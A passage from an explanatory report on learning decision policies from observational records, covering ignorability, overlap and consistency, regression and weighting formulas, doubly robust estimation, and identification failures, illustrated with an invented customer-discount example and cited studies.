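# Ignorability, overlap and consistency: what must be assumed to learn decision policies from past decisions

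## Past decisions, policies and potential outcomes

Policy learning uses records of past decisions and their outcomes to find a better rule for making the same kind of decision. A newspaper knows which subscribers it offered a discount and which cancelled. A hospital knows who received a drug and who survived, and a lender knows who got a loan and who repaid it. Organisations collect such records in the course of ordinary work, so they can try to learn from them without the delay and expense of an experiment.

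Each record holds the outcome of only one action. The newspaper never finds out whether a subscriber who received the discount and stayed would have stayed at full price. Managers, doctors and loan officers also choose actions for reasons, so the people who received one action tend to differ from those who received another. Any calculation of how a new rule would perform therefore depends on assumptions about outcomes that nobody saw, chiefly ignorability, overlap and consistency.

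### Records, policies and their value

For each unit, such as a customer, a patient or a loan application, a decision record contains the characteristics known before the decision (X), the action taken (A) and the outcome (Y). Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used such records from *The Boston Globe* in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*. For each of about 45,000 digital subscribers, X covered demographics such as zip code, account events such as a complaint or an expiring credit card, and the articles the person had read. A was either a price cut from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks or no price cut. Y was whether the subscriber cancelled, or how much revenue the subscriber brought in.

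X includes only information available before the decision, because information that arises afterwards can make predictions much more accurate and still be useless for deciding. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2023), a guide to learning from electronic health records, mentions a diagnostic model for skin cancer that relied on surgical marks, which exist only because a clinician has already acted.

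From here on, this report uses the invented example of a firm with 1,000 customers, 500 at high risk of leaving and 500 at low risk. Its managers gave a discount to 400 of the high-risk customers and 100 of the low-risk ones. X is the risk group, A is 1 for a discount and 0 for none, and Y is 1 if the customer stayed and 0 if they left.

| Risk of leaving (X) | Action (A) | Customers | Stayed | Stay rate |
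|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Discount | 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
| High | No discount | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Low | Discount | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Low | No discount | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |

The behaviour policy is the process that chose the recorded actions, here the managers' judgement. The propensity, written e(a | x), is the probability that this policy chose action a for a unit with characteristics x. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, defined the propensity score for a single treatment as the probability of receiving it given the observed characteristics. In the example, the propensity of a discount is 400/500 = 0.8 at high risk and 100/500 = 0.2 at low risk. The firm can only estimate these propensities from its files. At the *Globe*, the researchers knew every propensity exactly because they designed the behaviour policy themselves.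 They added random noise to each subscriber's predicted risk of cancelling and capped the chance of a discount at 50 per cent.

A policy, written π, is a rule that maps X to an action, or to probabilities of actions, and π(a | x) is the probability it assigns to action a at characteristics x. Examples are "discount the high-risk customers and nobody else", "discount everyone", "discount no one" and a coin toss. The value of a policy, V(π), is the average outcome if the firm were to apply π to the whole population; in the example, it is the share of the 1,000 customers who would stay. *Policy Evaluation I*, a tutorial chapter on these calculations, presents the average treatment effect as a special case, the value of treating everyone minus the value of treating no one.

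The table shows that the managers' own decisions kept 670 of 1,000 customers, an average outcome of 0.67. Any different policy would change the action for some customers, and the table has no outcomes for those customers under the new action.

The choice of Y also needs care, because a discount that keeps a customer may still lose money. Yang and colleagues put the cost of discounting a *Globe* subscriber who would not have cancelled at $15.52. A real firm would probably count revenue, but the example counts customers to keep the arithmetic short.

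### Predicting an outcome and prescribing an action

Prediction estimates the outcome for a unit with characteristics X under the decisions people were already making, while prescription concerns the outcome under an action not yet chosen. Organisations often move from prediction to prescription by setting a cut-off. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) includes the cases of a hospital system that pages a nurse when it labels a patient as high-risk for sepsis, and a label that steers extra advising towards students at risk of dropping out. These predictions matter because of the help they trigger, but a student's risk of dropping out does not measure how much advising would lower that risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a policy that maximises the average outcome acts where the effect of the action is large enough, which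 need not be where the risk is high.

An action meant to retain customers can make them more likely to leave. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, ran a randomised trial with 64,147 customers of a South American mobile phone company. The company telephoned 54,089 of them, recommended a plan that would have saved them money on their past usage, and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months if they switched. Over the next three months, 10.0 per cent of these customers left, compared with 6.4 per cent of those the company did not contact. The paper suggests that the call broke customers' inertia, so that some also looked at competitors, and that it drew attention to how much they had been overspending. The data supported both explanations.

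That trial shows that an offer can backfire on average. Eva Ascarza later studied which customers to target, in field experiments at a North American membership organisation and a Middle Eastern telecommunications firm. Targeting the customers most likely to respond to the offer, instead of those most likely to leave, lowered the rate of leaving by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* (2023). In some instances, targeting the customers most likely to leave drove more of them away. The subscription business in *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) had been sending retention messages to customers whose predicted retention score fell below 0.391. When it randomised the messages, it found that customers with very low scores responded negatively, and its analysts then derived a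 policy that selected only 6.47 per cent of customers.

Risk still matters because it limits the possible benefit. Yang and colleagues point out that a discount can lower a subscriber's chance of cancelling by at most 0.1 if that chance was 0.1 to begin with, and by up to 0.9 if it was 0.9. They used this as a reason to favour risky subscribers while gathering data. But the limit doesn't show how much a discount would actually help, and the policy they eventually learned gave some subscribers with very low risk a higher probability of a discount than it gave the riskiest. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI systems may also confuse risk with benefit, recommending the people at highest risk when a user asks who should receive a treatment.

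A model can predict outcomes accurately without showing whether the discount helps. Suppose the firm fits a model that predicts staying from the risk group alone. Of the 500 high-risk customers 230 stayed, and of the 500 low-risk customers 440 did, so the model predicts rates of 0.46 and 0.88. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates match the rates that occurred. Now suppose another firm has the same customers and the same pattern of discounts, but its high-risk customers stay at a rate of 0.42 with the discount and 0.62 without it. Then 168 of the 400 with the discount and 62 of the 100 without it stay, which is again 230 in total, so the model still predicts 0.46. The predictions are identical even though high-risk customers with the discount stayed more often than those without it in the first firm and less often in the second.

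*2-Step Agent* (2026), a study of how a decision maker should learn from a predictive model, makes the same point in a general form. Let Y = X + N·A + noise, where A is a dose measured from some reference level and N is the effect of one unit of it. In one world, past doses averaged 1 and N = 1; in the other, they averaged −1 and N = −1. The joint distribution of X and Y is the same in both worlds, so the best prediction of Y from X is X + 1 in both. In the paper's example, a decision maker who starts out expecting a benefit sees a perfectly calibrated prediction, revises that expectation the wrong way, and loses one unit of expected outcome. Knowing the true average of past doses would have led to the right choice, but a model fitted to X and Y alone leaves out information about A.

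Good predictions can also lead to poor decisions when the action has no effect on the predicted quantity. In *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, Bertsimas and Kallus (2014) simulated a company that must stock its warehouses before it knows demand and pays more for last-minute production. When the company planned around a single best guess of demand, its costs stayed needlessly high however much data it had, because the guess left out the remaining uncertainty.

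### The outcome of the action not taken

Potential outcomes give these distinctions a notation. Y(a) is the outcome a unit would have if it received action a, so each customer has two: Y(1) with the discount and Y(0) without it. The effect of the discount on a customer is Y(1) − Y(0). The value of a policy can now take an exact form, as in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025):

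V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) Y(a) ]

Here E is the average over the population, and the sum is over the possible actions. Under the policy "discount the high-risk customers only", each high-risk customer contributes Y(1) to the average and each low-risk customer contributes Y(0).

Each record contains only one of the two potential outcomes. If a customer received the discount and stayed, then Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) is missing. No later observation can supply it, because the moment of decision has passed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Imbens (2021), in *Causality in Econometrics*, a Nobel lecture, describes it as a missing data problem and credits the statistician Donald Rubin with putting potential outcomes at the centre of the subject. Imbens values the notation because researchers who use it must ask what intervention could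 have revealed the missing outcome. In this example, a manager could have revealed it by withholding the discount.

The more actions there are to choose from, the more potential outcomes go unobserved. When a firm sets a price, the potential outcomes form a demand curve, and Bertsimas and Kallus note that each record shows only one point on it. They add that many different sets of potential outcomes fit the same records and can lead to different best decisions.

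Even if the recorded outcomes are taken at face value, the firm's table leaves a wide range of possible values for each policy. Of the 500 customers who received no discount, 390 stayed. Anywhere from none to all of the other 500 might have stayed without their discount. The value of "discount no one", meaning the share of all customers who would stay under that policy, therefore lies between 390/1,000 = 0.39 and 890/1,000 = 0.89. By the same reasoning, 280 of the 500 discounted customers stayed, so the value of "discount everyone" lies between 0.28 and 0.78. Because the two ranges overlap, the records alone cannot rank the policies.

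### Identification, estimation and three assumptions

Those ranges would be just as wide if the firm had ten million customers in the same proportions. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind recorded, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Without further assumptions, the values of the two policies are not identified.

Estimation means approximating an identified quantity from a finite sample. The stay rate of 0.30 among high-risk customers without a discount is based on 100 people, so its standard error is about 0.046. With 10,000 people, it would be about 0.005. More data and better statistical models can improve an estimate, but they cannot determine a quantity that the assumptions do not identify. Doutreligne and colleagues therefore separate identification from estimation. The analyst first establishes what information would answer the causal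 question, then picks a statistical method. In their study of fluid treatment for sepsis, common mistakes at either step could spoil the result.

Three assumptions identify V(π). They appear, with small variations, in *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. Ignorability, also called unconfoundedness, means that among customers with the same recorded characteristics, the action a customer received was unrelated to how they would have fared under each action. Overlap, or positivity, means that every action under study had some chance of occurring at every relevant X. Consistency means that a customer's recorded outcome is their potential outcome under the action they received.

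### The raw comparison

A simple comparison of customers who received the discount with those who did not makes the discount look harmful. Of the 500 customers with a discount, 200 + 80 = 280 stayed, a rate of 0.56. Of the 500 without one, 30 + 360 = 390 stayed, a rate of 0.78, which is 22 percentage points higher.

Yet the two groups were different before anyone received anything. Managers had aimed the discount at customers who were likely to leave, so high-risk customers make up 80 per cent of the discounted group and 20 per cent of the other. The two raw rates are averages with those weights:

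With the discount: 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.56

Without the discount: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.78

Risk is a confounder, a factor that influences both which action the managers took and whether the customer stayed. Yang and colleagues found the same imbalance at the *Globe*, where the discounted subscribers had a higher risk of cancelling from the start. They expected the discounted group to have the lower survival curve if the discount did nothing. Its curve was mostly higher, so the effect was strong enough to be visible despite the imbalance. At the invented firm, the imbalance hides a gain of 20 points among high-risk customers and a loss of 10 points among low-risk ones. For a fair comparison, the groups that received different actions must have the same mix of risk.

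## How the three assumptions identify a policy's value

When the firm compares customers within a risk group, both sides of the comparison have the same mix of risk. To value a policy, the firm can take each group's stay rate under the action the policy chooses and average these rates, weighted by group size. For "discount the high-risk customers only", this gives 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.70, compared with 0.67 under the managers' decisions. This calculation uses only recorded outcomes, but V(π) is an average of potential outcomes, so the firm needs the three assumptions to treat the result as an estimate of V(π).

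### From potential outcomes to recorded averages

The proof starts from the definition of V(π) and swaps potential outcomes for recorded ones a step at a time. Kang (2024), in *Causal Inference*, a set of lecture notes, gives it for two actions. For any number of actions it reads:

V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) Y(a) ] (definition)

= E[ Σₐ π(a | X) E(Y(a) | X) ] (averaging within each X)

= E[ Σₐ π(a | X) E(Y(a) | A = a, X) ] (ignorability and overlap)

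= E[ Σₐ π(a | X) E(Y | A = a, X) ] (consistency)

The second line needs no causal assumption, because a policy takes only X as input. Among customers with the same X, even a randomised policy therefore cannot favour those with better potential outcomes.

The third line is the main causal step. E(Y(a) | X) is an average over everyone with characteristics X, including people who received some other action and whose Y(a) was therefore never recorded. Under ignorability, the people with characteristics X who did receive a have the same average Y(a), so we can use their average for the whole group. Overlap guarantees that such people exist. Without it, E(Y(a) | A = a, X) would be an average over an empty group.

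Consistency then lets us replace Y(a) with the recorded outcome Y for the people who received a. Every term in the last line comes from the records or the policy. That line is the regression formula, since a regression of the outcome on the action and the characteristics estimates E(Y | A = a, X).

By the formula, the value of "discount everyone" is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.65 and the value of "discount no one" is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.60. The average effect of the discount is therefore a gain of 5 percentage points, whereas the raw comparison showed a loss of 22. As a check, we can replace π with the managers' own propensities. The value is then 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.46 for the high-risk group and 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.88 for the low-risk group. These average to 0.67, which matches the recorded rate.

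### The weighting formula

A second formula reaches the same values without any stay rates. It keeps the records in which the managers happened to do what the policy would have done, and counts each one more heavily the less likely that action was:

V(π) = E[ (π(A | X) / e(A | X)) Y ]

To derive it, fix X and average over the action on file. Action a turns up with probability e(a | X), which cancels the propensity in the denominator:

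Σₐ e(a | X) × (π(a | X) / e(a | X)) × E(Y | A = a, X) = Σₐ π(a | X) E(Y | A = a, X)

Averaging over X gives back the regression formula. Overlap now appears as the condition that nobody divides by zero.

Under "discount everyone", each low-risk customer with a discount had a propensity of 0.2 and so counts as five customers. The 100 of them together represent all 500 people in their group. Each high-risk customer with a discount counts as 1.25. The two formulas agree for every policy:

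| Policy | Regression formula | Weighting formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount everyone | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.80 | (200/0.8 + 80/0.2) / 1,000 | 0.65 |
| Discount no one | 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 | (30/0.2 + 360/0.8) / 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Discount high-risk customers only | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 | (200/0.8 + 360/0.8) / 1,000 | 0.70 |

*Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights as creating a pseudo-population in which everyone receives every treatment. Its example has 50 invented patients, sick or healthy, whose doctors achieved a good outcome 60 per cent of the time. Reweighting those records shows that a different rule would have achieved 82 per cent.

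### Estimating the value and choosing a policy

The firm can read stay rates and propensities off a table when there are only two risk groups. If there are thousands of combinations of characteristics, it has to model both, and either model may be wrong. A doubly robust estimate uses both models. It starts with the outcome model's predictions, then adds the weighted average of that model's errors on the records where the recorded action matches the policy's choice.

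Suppose the firm's outcome model predicts a stay rate of 0.70 for low-risk customers with a discount, when the true rate is 0.80. The regression formula then values "discount everyone" at 0.60. But the 100 low-risk customers who received the discount stayed 10 percentage points more often than the model predicts, and each counts five times, so the correction adds 100 × 5 × 0.10 / 1,000 = 0.05 and brings the estimate back to 0.65. If the outcome model is right and the propensities are wrong, the outcome model's errors average zero in each group and the correction adds nothing. The estimate is therefore correct in large samples if either model is right.

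The combination also helps when both models converge, but slowly. In *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018) consider the case where the errors of all the fitted models shrink like n^(−1/4), with n the number of records. The bound guaranteed for a policy chosen by plain weighting then shrinks only at that rate, while the doubly robust bound shrinks like n^(−1/2). Going from 10,000 records to 160,000 cuts the plain-weighting bound to a half and the doubly robust bound to a quarter.

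Choosing a policy is a harder statistical problem than valuing one, because the search tends to pick out whichever policy the noise happens to flatter. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, set up the problem in a form that much later work has adopted. The organisation first fixes a class Π of acceptable policies. It might admit only policies that fit a budget, or only short decision trees that an ambulance crew can follow in the field. The regret of a policy is its shortfall from the best member of the class:

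R(π) = max{ V(π′) : π′ in Π } − V(π)

If Π contains every policy based on risk, the best value is 0.70, and "discount everyone" has a regret of 0.05. If the firm must treat all customers alike, the best value is 0.65 and the same policy has zero regret.

For two actions and under ignorability, their method gives each record a score:

Γ = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + [ (A − e(X)) / (e(X)(1 − e(X))) ] × (Y − μ_A(X))

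Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the estimated average outcomes with and without the action, and e(X) is the propensity of the action. A high-risk customer who received the discount and stayed scores 0.20 + 1.25 × 0.50 = 0.825, and one who left scores −0.425. Across the 400 of them the scores average 0.20, the gain for the group, although a single score is not an estimate of the effect on that customer. The method then searches Π for the policy with the largest total, adding Γ for each unit the policy treats and subtracting Γ for each unit it does not. Standard classification software can do this, using the sign of each score as the label and its size as the weight.

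Athey and Wager prove in *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (*Econometrica*, 2021) that the regret of the chosen policy is at most of the order of √(d/n). Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of Π, the largest number of units that policies in the class can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. Four times the data halves the bound, and a richer class needs more data for the same guarantee. The proof also requires strict overlap, which keeps the weights from growing without limit.

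### A second world with the same records

None of these methods can detect a failure of ignorability. Suppose the 400 high-risk customers who received a discount would have had a retention rate of 0.60 without it, instead of the 0.30 that ignorability implies. This could happen if the managers favoured customers who had complained but liked the service. All other rates are unchanged.

| High-risk customers | Number | Stay rate with discount | Without discount, first world | Without discount, second world |
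|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the discount | 400 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Did not receive it | 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All | 500 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Both worlds produce the firm's table, because the only rate that differs is for an action those 400 customers did not receive. In the second world, the discount lowers the average stay rate from 0.54 to 0.50 for high-risk customers and, as before, from 0.90 to 0.80 for low-risk customers. The best policy there is therefore to discount nobody, which has a value of 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.72. The regression, weighting and doubly robust calculations all give that policy a value of 0.60. Any formula that uses only the records gives the same answer in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one.

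Deploying the recommended policy would not reveal the mistake either. "Discount the high-risk customers only" has a value of 0.70 in both worlds, so the firm would see 70 per cent of customers stay, as forecast, and might conclude that its analysis was sound. Yet it would lose 20 more customers in every 1,000 than if it offered no discounts. To tell the worlds apart, the firm would have to withhold the discount from a random sample of high-risk customers and see whether 30 or 54 per cent stayed.

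Consistency and overlap hold in both worlds, but ignorability holds in only one. Calculations from the table can't establish whether real managers' choices satisfy ignorability, because that depends on how the managers make them.

### What each question requires

The third line of the proof requires less than full ignorability. It needs only the averages to agree, E(Y(a) | A = a, X) = E(Y(a) | X), for the actions the policy takes. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, define confounding as the failure of this equality. If Y were revenue, the calculation would still hold if the managers had favoured customers with erratic spending, provided those customers' average potential revenue matched that of others with the same X. For a yes-or-no outcome such as staying, the average determines the whole distribution, so the weaker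 condition allows little more than ignorability does.

Some questions involve only one of the potential outcomes. To learn whether the managers' discounts helped, the firm needs to know how many of the customers who received them would have stayed at full price. Kang shows that identifying this effect on the treated requires independence only for Y(0). In the example, the managers kept 670 customers and "discount no one" would have kept 600, so the discounts saved 70. In the second world, where the assumption about Y(0) fails, the firm lost 50 customers because of the discounts. Kang adds that in practice the weaker assumption is seldom much easier to defend than the full one.

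How much overlap is needed also depends on the policy, because the weighting formula divides only by the propensities of the actions the policy takes. If the managers had never discounted a low-risk customer, the firm could still value "discount the high-risk customers only" at 0.70, because that policy never discounts a low-risk customer either. But the firm could no longer value "discount everyone", so it could not tell which policy was better.

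A policy can use fewer characteristics than we adjust for when estimating its value. Athey and Wager mention fairness rules that allow a policy to depend on test scores or income but not on other characteristics in the data. The firm may likewise decide to treat everyone alike, in which case it compares the risk-adjusted rates of 0.65 and 0.60. If it didn't adjust for risk, it would compare the raw rates of 0.56 and 0.78 and choose wrongly.

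Two earlier methods for learning tree-shaped policies did not separate these roles. They relied on the assumption that, within each group the tree creates, past actions were unrelated to the recorded characteristics, so they adjusted only for the policy's own groups. Jo and colleagues constructed examples in which this assumption fails. The trees these methods reported as optimal could be severely suboptimal, and could even split people on characteristics that predicted neither the past action nor the outcome.

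Using fewer characteristics also has a drawback. Treating everyone alike scores 5 points lower than the best policy based on risk, however much data the firm gathers. But finer groups each contain fewer records, so the firm is more likely to misjudge them. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews the economic literature on this trade-off, which began with Manski in 2004. Manski derived sample sizes large enough to ensure that using all the characteristics gives a better worst-case guarantee than using the coarser groups.

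A comparison of two policies requires effects only where they disagree. With two actions, and π(X) now standing for the probability of the discount, the difference in value is:

V(π₁) − V(π₂) = E[ (π₁(X) − π₂(X)) τ(X) ]

Here τ(X) = E(Y(1) − Y(0) | X) is the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the average effect among units with the same X. "Discount the high-risk customers only" and "discount no one" differ only for high-risk customers, so the difference in value is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 and does not depend on the effect on low-risk customers. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, use a similar idea to compare a new policy with an existing one that depends on unrecorded factors. Some of the uncertainty does not affect the comparison, so an analyst can ignore it. They applied the method to a proposed change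 in a health-care enrolment policy.

To find the best policy, the firm needs only the sign of the CATE at each X. The value of a policy is E[Y(0)] + E[π(X)τ(X)], and the choice of policy doesn't affect the first term. The second is largest when the policy acts wherever τ(X) is positive and nowhere else. If the firm knew only that the gain among high-risk customers was between 5 and 25 points, it would still know to offer them the discount, but not whether doing so would keep 25 customers or 125.

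Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *On a necessary and sufficient identification condition of optimal treatment regimes*, show when the data can identify the sign of the CATE without identifying its size. They allow for hidden confounding and use an instrument, a factor that shifts the action but affects the outcome only through it, such as a randomly timed reminder to managers that discounts exist. Within each X, the analyst divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the action. This ratio weights people by how strongly the instrument shifts their action, so it can differ from the CATE when people with larger shifts benefit more or less than others. The paper gives the exact condition under which the ratio has the same sign as the CATE. This condition can hold even when the data identify neither the CATE nor the value of any policy.

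Fernández-Loría and Provost conclude from the same fact that a large confounded data set can lead to better decisions than a small experiment, because its estimates vary less and may still fall on the correct side of the decision threshold. For example, if a firm sends an offer whenever it raises the chance of a purchase by at least 1 per cent, overestimating an effect that is truly above 1 per cent does not change the decision. A firm cannot tell from its records when this has happened. At the invented firm, the decision would change if hidden confounding accounted for more than 20 points of the apparent gain, and in the second world it accounts for 24.

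Some wrong decisions lower a policy's value more than others. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) states the learning problem as minimising the average of |τ(X)| over the units for which the policy chooses wrongly. Denying a discount to the high-risk group lowers value by 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, and giving one to the low-risk group lowers it by 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Errors in estimating τ(X) don't lower value if the estimate has the right sign. In *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025) prove that some of the best available estimators of the CATE can be suboptimal for decisions, because they are fitted partly for accuracy far from zero, where it cannot change the choice. More data doesn't always close the gap. Fernández-Loría and Provost cite a playlist problem at Spotify in which, even with more than half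 a billion observations, models trained to choose actions did better than models trained to estimate effects.

### The exact condition for average effects

Ignorability, overlap and consistency are together enough to identify an average effect, but other assumptions can also identify it. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition that any set of assumptions about past actions and outcomes must meet to do so.

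To identify the average outcome without the discount, E[Y(0)], we make assumptions that rule out some possible worlds. We describe each world by P(x, y), the share of customers with characteristics x and potential outcome Y(0) = y, and p(x, y), the probability that such a customer went without the discount. Unlike an ordinary propensity, p may depend on the potential outcome, a dependence that ignorability rules out. The records give us the distribution of X and the product p(x, y)P(x, y), which is the share of customers who have characteristics x, went without the discount and had outcome y.

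For every pair of worlds that the assumptions allow, the condition requires at least one of three things: the two worlds have the same average outcome, they have different distributions of X, or their products differ somewhere. Two allowed worlds with different average outcomes must therefore produce different records. The same must hold for Y(1). Cai and colleagues prove that the average effect is identified if and only if the condition holds. To show that it is necessary, they use a pair that violates it to build two complete worlds with identical records but different effects.

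The firm's two worlds are such a pair. In the first world, 30 per cent of high-risk customers would stay without a discount, and the managers withheld it from 20 per cent of those who would stay, so the product is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. In the second world, 54 per cent would stay without one, and the managers withheld it from one in nine of them, so the product is again 0.06. For customers who would leave without a discount, the product is 0.14 in both worlds. Ignorability rules out the second world, because there the chance of going without a discount depends on whether the customer would have stayed without one.

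Other assumptions can also identify the average effect. Cai and colleagues allow ignorability to fail but assume that every probability p lies between c and 1 − c. Hidden selection can then make two outcome distributions produce the same records only if their densities are everywhere within a factor of (1 − c)/c of each other, which is 9 when c = 0.1. Two normal distributions with the same spread but different means exceed any fixed factor far enough out in the tails, so they cannot produce the same records. If the analyst knows that outcomes are normally distributed, the average effect is therefore identified despite the hidden confounding.

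This doesn't help the firm, because staying is a yes-or-no outcome with no tails. The chances of staying and leaving in its two worlds differ by a factor of 1.8 at most. Even for a continuous outcome such as revenue, the result replaces an assumption about how managers chose with one about the exact shape of the tails, where real data sets have the fewest records. Cai and colleagues also need a stronger version of the condition to guarantee accurate estimates from finite samples. They also treat the reverse case, where ignorability holds but some people had no chance of one of the actions. The analyst must then know enough about the shape of the outcomes to extrapolate.

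### The population and the environment

V(π) is an average over the population that produced the records, under the conditions of that time, but the firm wants to know what will happen next year. Opocher points out that the standard theory of policy choice assumes, usually implicitly, that the population behind the data and the population the policy will apply to have the same distribution. Ignorability, overlap and consistency can all hold in the records even when this assumption is false.

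A change in the mix of customers is the milder problem. Suppose only 20 per cent of next year's customers are at high risk, and each group responds as before. "Discount everyone" is then worth 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.74 and "discount no one" is worth 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.78, so their order reverses. "Discount the high-risk customers only" is still the best policy, at 0.82, because the sign of the effect within each group has not changed. If the firm knows the new mix, it can recalculate each policy's value using the new proportions.

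Reweighting does not help if people with the same X begin to respond differently. For example, customers who used to stay at full price might leave once a competitor offers a cheaper service. In a medical example from Athey and Wager, patients may follow a treatment more faithfully when their own doctor prescribes it than when a trial assigns it at random. Assigning the treatment in the trial would then have a different effect from prescribing it in the clinic. Randomisation does not solve this problem, because even a perfect experiment measures effects only for its participants and under the conditions they were in.

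## Ignorability: what the record must contain and when past decisions satisfy it

The firm's two worlds produced the same table because they differed only in why managers gave discounts. Ignorability is an assumption about those reasons. Formally, for every action a under study, Y(a) is independent of A given X. Among high-risk customers, the 400 who received a discount and the 100 who did not must have the same distribution of Y(1) and the same distribution of Y(0). We can justify this assumption only from knowledge of how people or software made the decisions.

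### Versions of the assumption

Different authors have used "ignorable" for different conditions. Rubin (1978), in *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, called a way of assigning treatments ignorable if it is a known probabilistic function of recorded values, which can include outcomes. Suppose a hospital uses earlier patients' results to calculate each new patient's chance of receiving each drug, favouring whichever has worked better so far. The assignments then depend on outcomes, but an analyst who has the results and the formula knows how the hospital chose.

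The more familiar version comes from Rosenbaum and Rubin's 1983 paper on the propensity score. Their strong ignorability requires the pair (Y(0), Y(1)) to be independent of A given X, and it also includes overlap, the requirement that every propensity lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Requiring the action to be independent of the pair of potential outcomes is slightly stronger than requiring it to be independent of each one separately. Suppose there are four equally common types of customer: those who stay either way, those who leave either way, those who stay only with a discount and those who stay only without one. If managers give the discount to the first two types, half of the discounted customers and half of the others would stay with a discount, and half of each group would stay without one. Each potential outcome is then independent of the action, but the pair is not. Real managers are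 unlikely to choose like this. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, doubts that with two actions the separate condition is ever plausible when the joint one is not.

The calculation of V(π) strictly needs only independence of means, which is a still weaker condition. In a review, *Nonparametric Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Under Exogeneity*, Imbens (2004) observes that a convincing case for this condition is usually just as convincing for full ignorability, because the weaker condition depends on the scale of the outcome. In the earlier example, managers favour erratic spenders. If these customers would bring in $50 or $150 with equal probability and steady ones would bring in $100, the average revenue is the same for both groups and the condition holds in dollars. It fails for the logarithm of revenue, which averages 4.46 for the erratic spenders and 4.61 for the steady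 ones.

Ignorability holds if X satisfies Judea Pearl's back-door condition in a correct causal diagram, where an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The condition requires that X contain no consequence of the action and block every back-door path. A back-door path connects the action to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the action, as in discount ← risk → staying. Adjusting for a variable on a path blocks the path, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable.

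The diagram also shows that X need not contain every cause of the outcome. Suppose quarrels with the support desk make customers leave, and managers learn of a quarrel only from a warning flag on the account. This creates the path discount ← flag ← quarrel → staying. Adjusting for the flag blocks that path, even if nobody recorded the quarrel.

### Accurate models, extra variables and real effects

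An accurate outcome model does not show that ignorability holds, because no test set contains the rate at which the discounted customers would have stayed without a discount. Ignorability can also hold when predictions are poor, as it would for a firm that decided each discount by coin toss and recorded nothing about its customers.

Adding variables to X can also make the estimate worse. Imbens stresses that X must not contain anything the action affects. Suppose the firm assigns discounts by coin toss. In the following month, 80 per cent of customers with a discount use the service, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Users stay at a rate of 0.90 and non-users at 0.40, whether or not they have a discount. The discount therefore raises the stay rate from 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.60 to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80. An analyst who compares customers with the same usage finds no effect,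 because the discount works only by changing usage.

Limiting X to information from before the decision avoids this mistake, but Imbens notes that it is not enough. A collider is a variable that two other factors both influence, and adjusting for it can create an association between those factors. Suppose half of the firm's managers are behind on a sales target and discount all their customers, while the other half discount none. Half of every manager's customers are dissatisfied. Dissatisfied customers stay at a rate of 0.40 and satisfied ones at 0.80, whether or not they get a discount. Customers with and without a discount therefore both stay at a rate of 0.60, and the raw comparison correctly shows no effect.

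Suppose that, before any manager decides, software flags each account whose manager is behind or whose customer is dissatisfied. Flagged customers who get a discount are an even mix of satisfied and dissatisfied, and their retention rate is 0.60. Flagged customers who don't get one have managers who met their targets, so they must all be dissatisfied, and their retention rate is 0.40. Adjusting for the flag therefore makes the discount appear to raise retention by 20 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

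Variables that affect only the action are not confounders, so adjusting for them removes no bias. Doing so weakens overlap and can increase the bias from a hidden confounder. Suppose the action is A = Z + U and the outcome is Y = U, where Z and U are independent with variance 1. Z affects only the action, U is a hidden confounder, and the action has no effect on the outcome. A regression of Y on A gives a slope of 1/2, but if the analyst also adjusts for Z, the slope is 1. The slope rises because adjusting for Z removes the half of the variance in A that is unrelated to the outcome, leaving only the half that comes from U.

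Actions can affect outcomes even when ignorability holds. Ignorability concerns how the action is related to Y(0) and Y(1), which describe a customer before anyone decides. The action then determines which of the two is recorded. In a randomised trial of a drug that saves every patient who would otherwise die, ignorability holds, and the action determines whether those patients survive.

### The case for managers' decisions

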